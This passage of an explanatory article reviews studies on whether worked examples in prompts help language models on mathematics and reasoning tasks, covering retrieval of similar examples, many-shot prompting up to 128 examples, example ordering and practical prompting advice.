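| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
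| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Examples raised Qwen2.5 72B's score on these puzzles by 16 points, though they had not helped it on school mathematics. One difference is that the puzzles ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, and a model may need a few examples to interpret the premises with the intended strictness. Qwen3.5's gains came with its thinking mode switched off, so they don't show that examples help a model that reasons at length.

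Examples without solutions can also lead the model to look for a pattern in the numbers instead of using what it knows. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 60 tasks that require a scientific formula, giving it ten example problems with only their answers. Accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 72.7%. In one problem, the model correctly worked out the quantity that two competing firms would sell, but then estimated the benefit to consumers by drawing a line between two examples and got 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5.

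In geoscience, worked examples raised accuracy from 55.3% to 68.7%. The model often used the right formula but with the wrong convention for a parameter, and the examples compensated for this error.

### Long solutions for reasoning models

DeepSeek's researchers had warned that few-shot prompts might make R1 worse. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better examples would avoid the problem. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems and R1's full reasoning for them from a collection of about 114,000 problems. They gave these examples to three Qwen3 models and two smaller models trained on R1's outputs. All five models could reason at length with or without examples.

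One worked example lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5% and three by 4 to 8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drops there are rough estimates, but every model did worse on both tests. Even the models trained on R1's reasoning did worse when the prompt included more of it.

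Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a model copies steps from a problem that only looks similar. In their main illustration, the task in the example is to make two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 that are as close together as possible. The test question is about eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once and are divisible by 22. The model concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this as an idea wrongly copied from the example.

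But that conclusion is correct: the two sums must be equal. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the sums to differ by a multiple of 11. An odd difference is impossible because the total is even. A difference of 22 would make the sums 29 and 7, but four different nonzero digits add up to at least 10. If the model got the problem wrong, the mistake must have been elsewhere, perhaps in forgetting that the last digit has to be even. The paper's chemistry cases do contain errors, though it is hard to tell whether the examples caused them.

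The second cause is that the model does not use a relevant method shown in the worked examples. One example turns a rule about neighbors into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The test question has eight people choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbor on both sides. The same method would list every run of three adjacent chairs as forbidden. The model instead solved the problem as if no two people could sit next to each other, which leaves 9 possible sets of chairs instead of 2,907.

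As a quick fix, Wang and colleagues let the model reason with the example in view and then removed it before the model wrote its answer. This recovered some of the loss, but the model still did worse than with no example. Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, has three stages:

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one, without solving it.
2. It uses this comparison to pick out ideas in the example's solution that might carry over.
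3. It solves the new question with these notes but without the solution they came from.

An extended version also has the model check its reasoning for errors and revise it up to three times. The next table compares both versions with majority voting without examples on AIME 2025.

| Model | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | Vote over 3 | With revision | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
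| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Insight-to-Solve turned a loss into a gain of 4 to 6 points, but it isn't clear that the examples caused the improvement. The method has the model work on each question several times, and there was no test of the same stages without an example. The 14B model scored 56.7% when it criticized and revised its own answer without an example, which was higher than its score with the basic version of Insight-to-Solve. A vote over 32 answers also beat the extended version for all three models, but on GPQA the extended version beat the vote for two of the three.

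### From 16 examples to 128

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so one can also try far more examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 worked examples for geometry and number theory problems from MATH and for DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels.

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
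| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Chung and colleagues report near-steady improvement for the Qwen3 models on mathematics as examples are added, but in their table Qwen3 14B's geometry score fell slightly up to 64 examples and rose only at 128. GPT-5.2's geometry score didn't rise at all. The results don't include a zero-shot score, so we can't tell from them whether 128 examples work better than none.

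Models without a reasoning mode were less predictable. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse with more examples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% on geometry with 16 examples, 22.2% with 32 and 32.8% with 90. Its scores also varied a lot with the order of the examples.

Chung and colleagues tested whether the models learned methods from the solutions by keeping all the questions and answers but replacing every solution with the one from the first example. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128, Qwen3 14B's geometry score dropped from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. They take the drops as evidence that the models learn methods from the solutions.

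Having the right solutions in the worked examples probably helps to some extent, but most of the benefit of adding examples didn't depend on it. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3 8B's score by 9.4 points with the right solutions and by 8.1 with the wrong ones. For Qwen3 14B, the gains were 6.9 and 3.5 points.

Answer format might explain some of the rest. Scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, and 66% is strangely low for Qwen3 14B, which solved 99.4% of a broader set of MATH problems within five attempts in tests by Struppek and colleagues. Many of its geometry answers may have been correct but in the wrong format, and more examples would have shown it the expected format.

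### Easy to follow and in a good order

Chung and colleagues propose that examples work best if the model can easily understand them. Their evidence is that models usually did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's. With 128 number theory examples, Qwen3 14B scored 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's. Even solutions that had led to wrong answers could help. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with 16 such solutions of its own and 23.6% with the dataset's solutions.

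Solutions from a stronger model helped only when there were few examples. With 16 or 32 number theory examples, Qwen3 8B scored 2 to 3 points higher using solutions from Qwen3 14B than using its own. It scored 3 points lower with 64 examples and 7 points lower with 128. So a familiar style isn't the only thing that matters, at least when there are few examples.

This could be compatible with Fu and colleagues' rule of choosing solutions with the most steps, though the two may sound like opposites. A solution can be long and still easy for a model to follow, especially if the model wrote it. Fu and colleagues varied the number of steps, while Chung and colleagues varied who wrote the solution, and neither team compared long and short solutions by the same model.

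The second proposal is to arrange the examples so that the subject changes gradually. Chung and colleagues turn each example into an embedding, so that a sequence of examples becomes a path. If $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the step from example $i$ to the next one, the angle $\theta_i$ by which the path turns at example $i$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{\mathbf{s}_{i-1} \cdot \mathbf{s}_i}{|\mathbf{s}_{i-1}| \, |\mathbf{s}_i|}.$$

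A small angle means that the next example continues in roughly the same direction. Across random orders of the same 128 examples, sharper turns went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.55). Curvilinear Demonstration Selection looks for an order with small turns and short distances between neighbors. Despite its name, the method only sorts examples that someone has already selected, which takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

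The new order raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 76.0% to 81.2% with 16 examples and from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64, but only from 75.8% to 76.0% with 128. Sixteen well-ordered examples did better than 128 in any order the researchers tried. In a control, GPT-5.2 scored 72.7% with 16 examples in an order with deliberately sharp turns and 80.4% with the same examples in a smooth order. Qwen3 14B gained up to 3.8 points on geometry but lost slightly with 16 examples. On number theory the effect was small for both models, except that GPT-5.2 gained 3.5 points with 64 examples.

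The paper also reports that order matters more as the number of examples grows. A repeat with new examples only partly supports this. For Qwen2.5 14B, the standard deviation across random orders rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points, but for Qwen3 14B it was 0.9 with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128.

The effect of the edited examples also depends on their position and the model. In the sentiment test, Qiu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited examples came last, right before the question, while Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first.

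### Why the studies disagree

Worked examples can help reasoning models, although some studies find that they hurt. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five short worked examples to models trained on R1's outputs, and most did much better. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 with the question alone, 13.3% with "Let's think step by step" and 43.3% with the examples.

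The most likely explanation is that something went wrong in the runs without examples. The 7B model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 here, but 42.0% on AIME 2025 without examples in tests by Wang and colleagues. Ge and colleagues found that many outputs on MATH contained fewer than 30 thinking tokens. On AIME, the 32B model averaged 414 reflections (such as "Wait") per question, which suggests it was repeating itself. The examples cut this to fewer than three. They evidently restored normal reasoning, which is useful but doesn't show that they would help a model that was already working properly.

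How researchers chose the examples probably explains more. Wang and colleagues used only the most similar problems. Chung and colleagues compared similar, dissimilar and unselected examples across five models. On all three reasoning tasks, the most similar examples did worse than the dissimilar examples, the unselected ones, or both.

A retrieved example that resembles the test question is only useful if the two need similar solutions. One geometry question gives a right triangle with sides of 60 and 80 and asks how the altitude divides the longest side. The example retrieved for it also involves right triangles, but its solution depends on 60-degree angles, which the test question doesn't have. In Fu and colleagues' tests, retrieval worked very well on MathQA because many of its questions were near-copies with different numbers.

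Long solutions could also be the cause. R1's reasoning for the AIME examples averaged 6,142 tokens, about three times the length of Fu and colleagues' whole prompt of eight complex examples. But long prompts don't always lower scores, since Qwen3 14B scored highest on mathematics with 128 examples. A single long chain that often changes direction may distract a model more than many tidy solutions, but nobody has compared the two on the same model and questions.

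The number of examples is the hardest factor to judge. Wang and colleagues found that one example worked better than three, and Ge and colleagues also found that one worked best. In some of the tests by Chung and colleagues, however, 128 examples worked better than 16. These studies used different examples and tested mostly different numbers of them, so their results don't really contradict each other.

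### When examples are worth including

A prompt that gives a reasoning model a familiar kind of mathematics problem should start with no examples. If the model's answers are right but a program can't read them, the prompt should first add a clear instruction about the format, then one short example if that doesn't work. The example should include its solution, because examples that show only the answer can stop a model from reasoning.

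Worked examples are most likely to help when the task depends on something the model can't know or tends to get wrong. Suppose an insurer refunds unused months, counts any started month as used, and deducts a fee before rounding. A model can do the arithmetic, but it may round before deducting the fee, and a worked refund shows the order of the steps more clearly than a paragraph of rules. Two or three examples should cover different cases, including one with irrelevant details if real requests contain them. A small or old model may need examples even for ordinary word problems.

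With dozens of examples, it makes sense to have the model write the solutions, then check them and test the examples in a few different orders. The comparison should always include a prompt with the same instructions and no examples, which most of these examples failed to beat on school mathematics.
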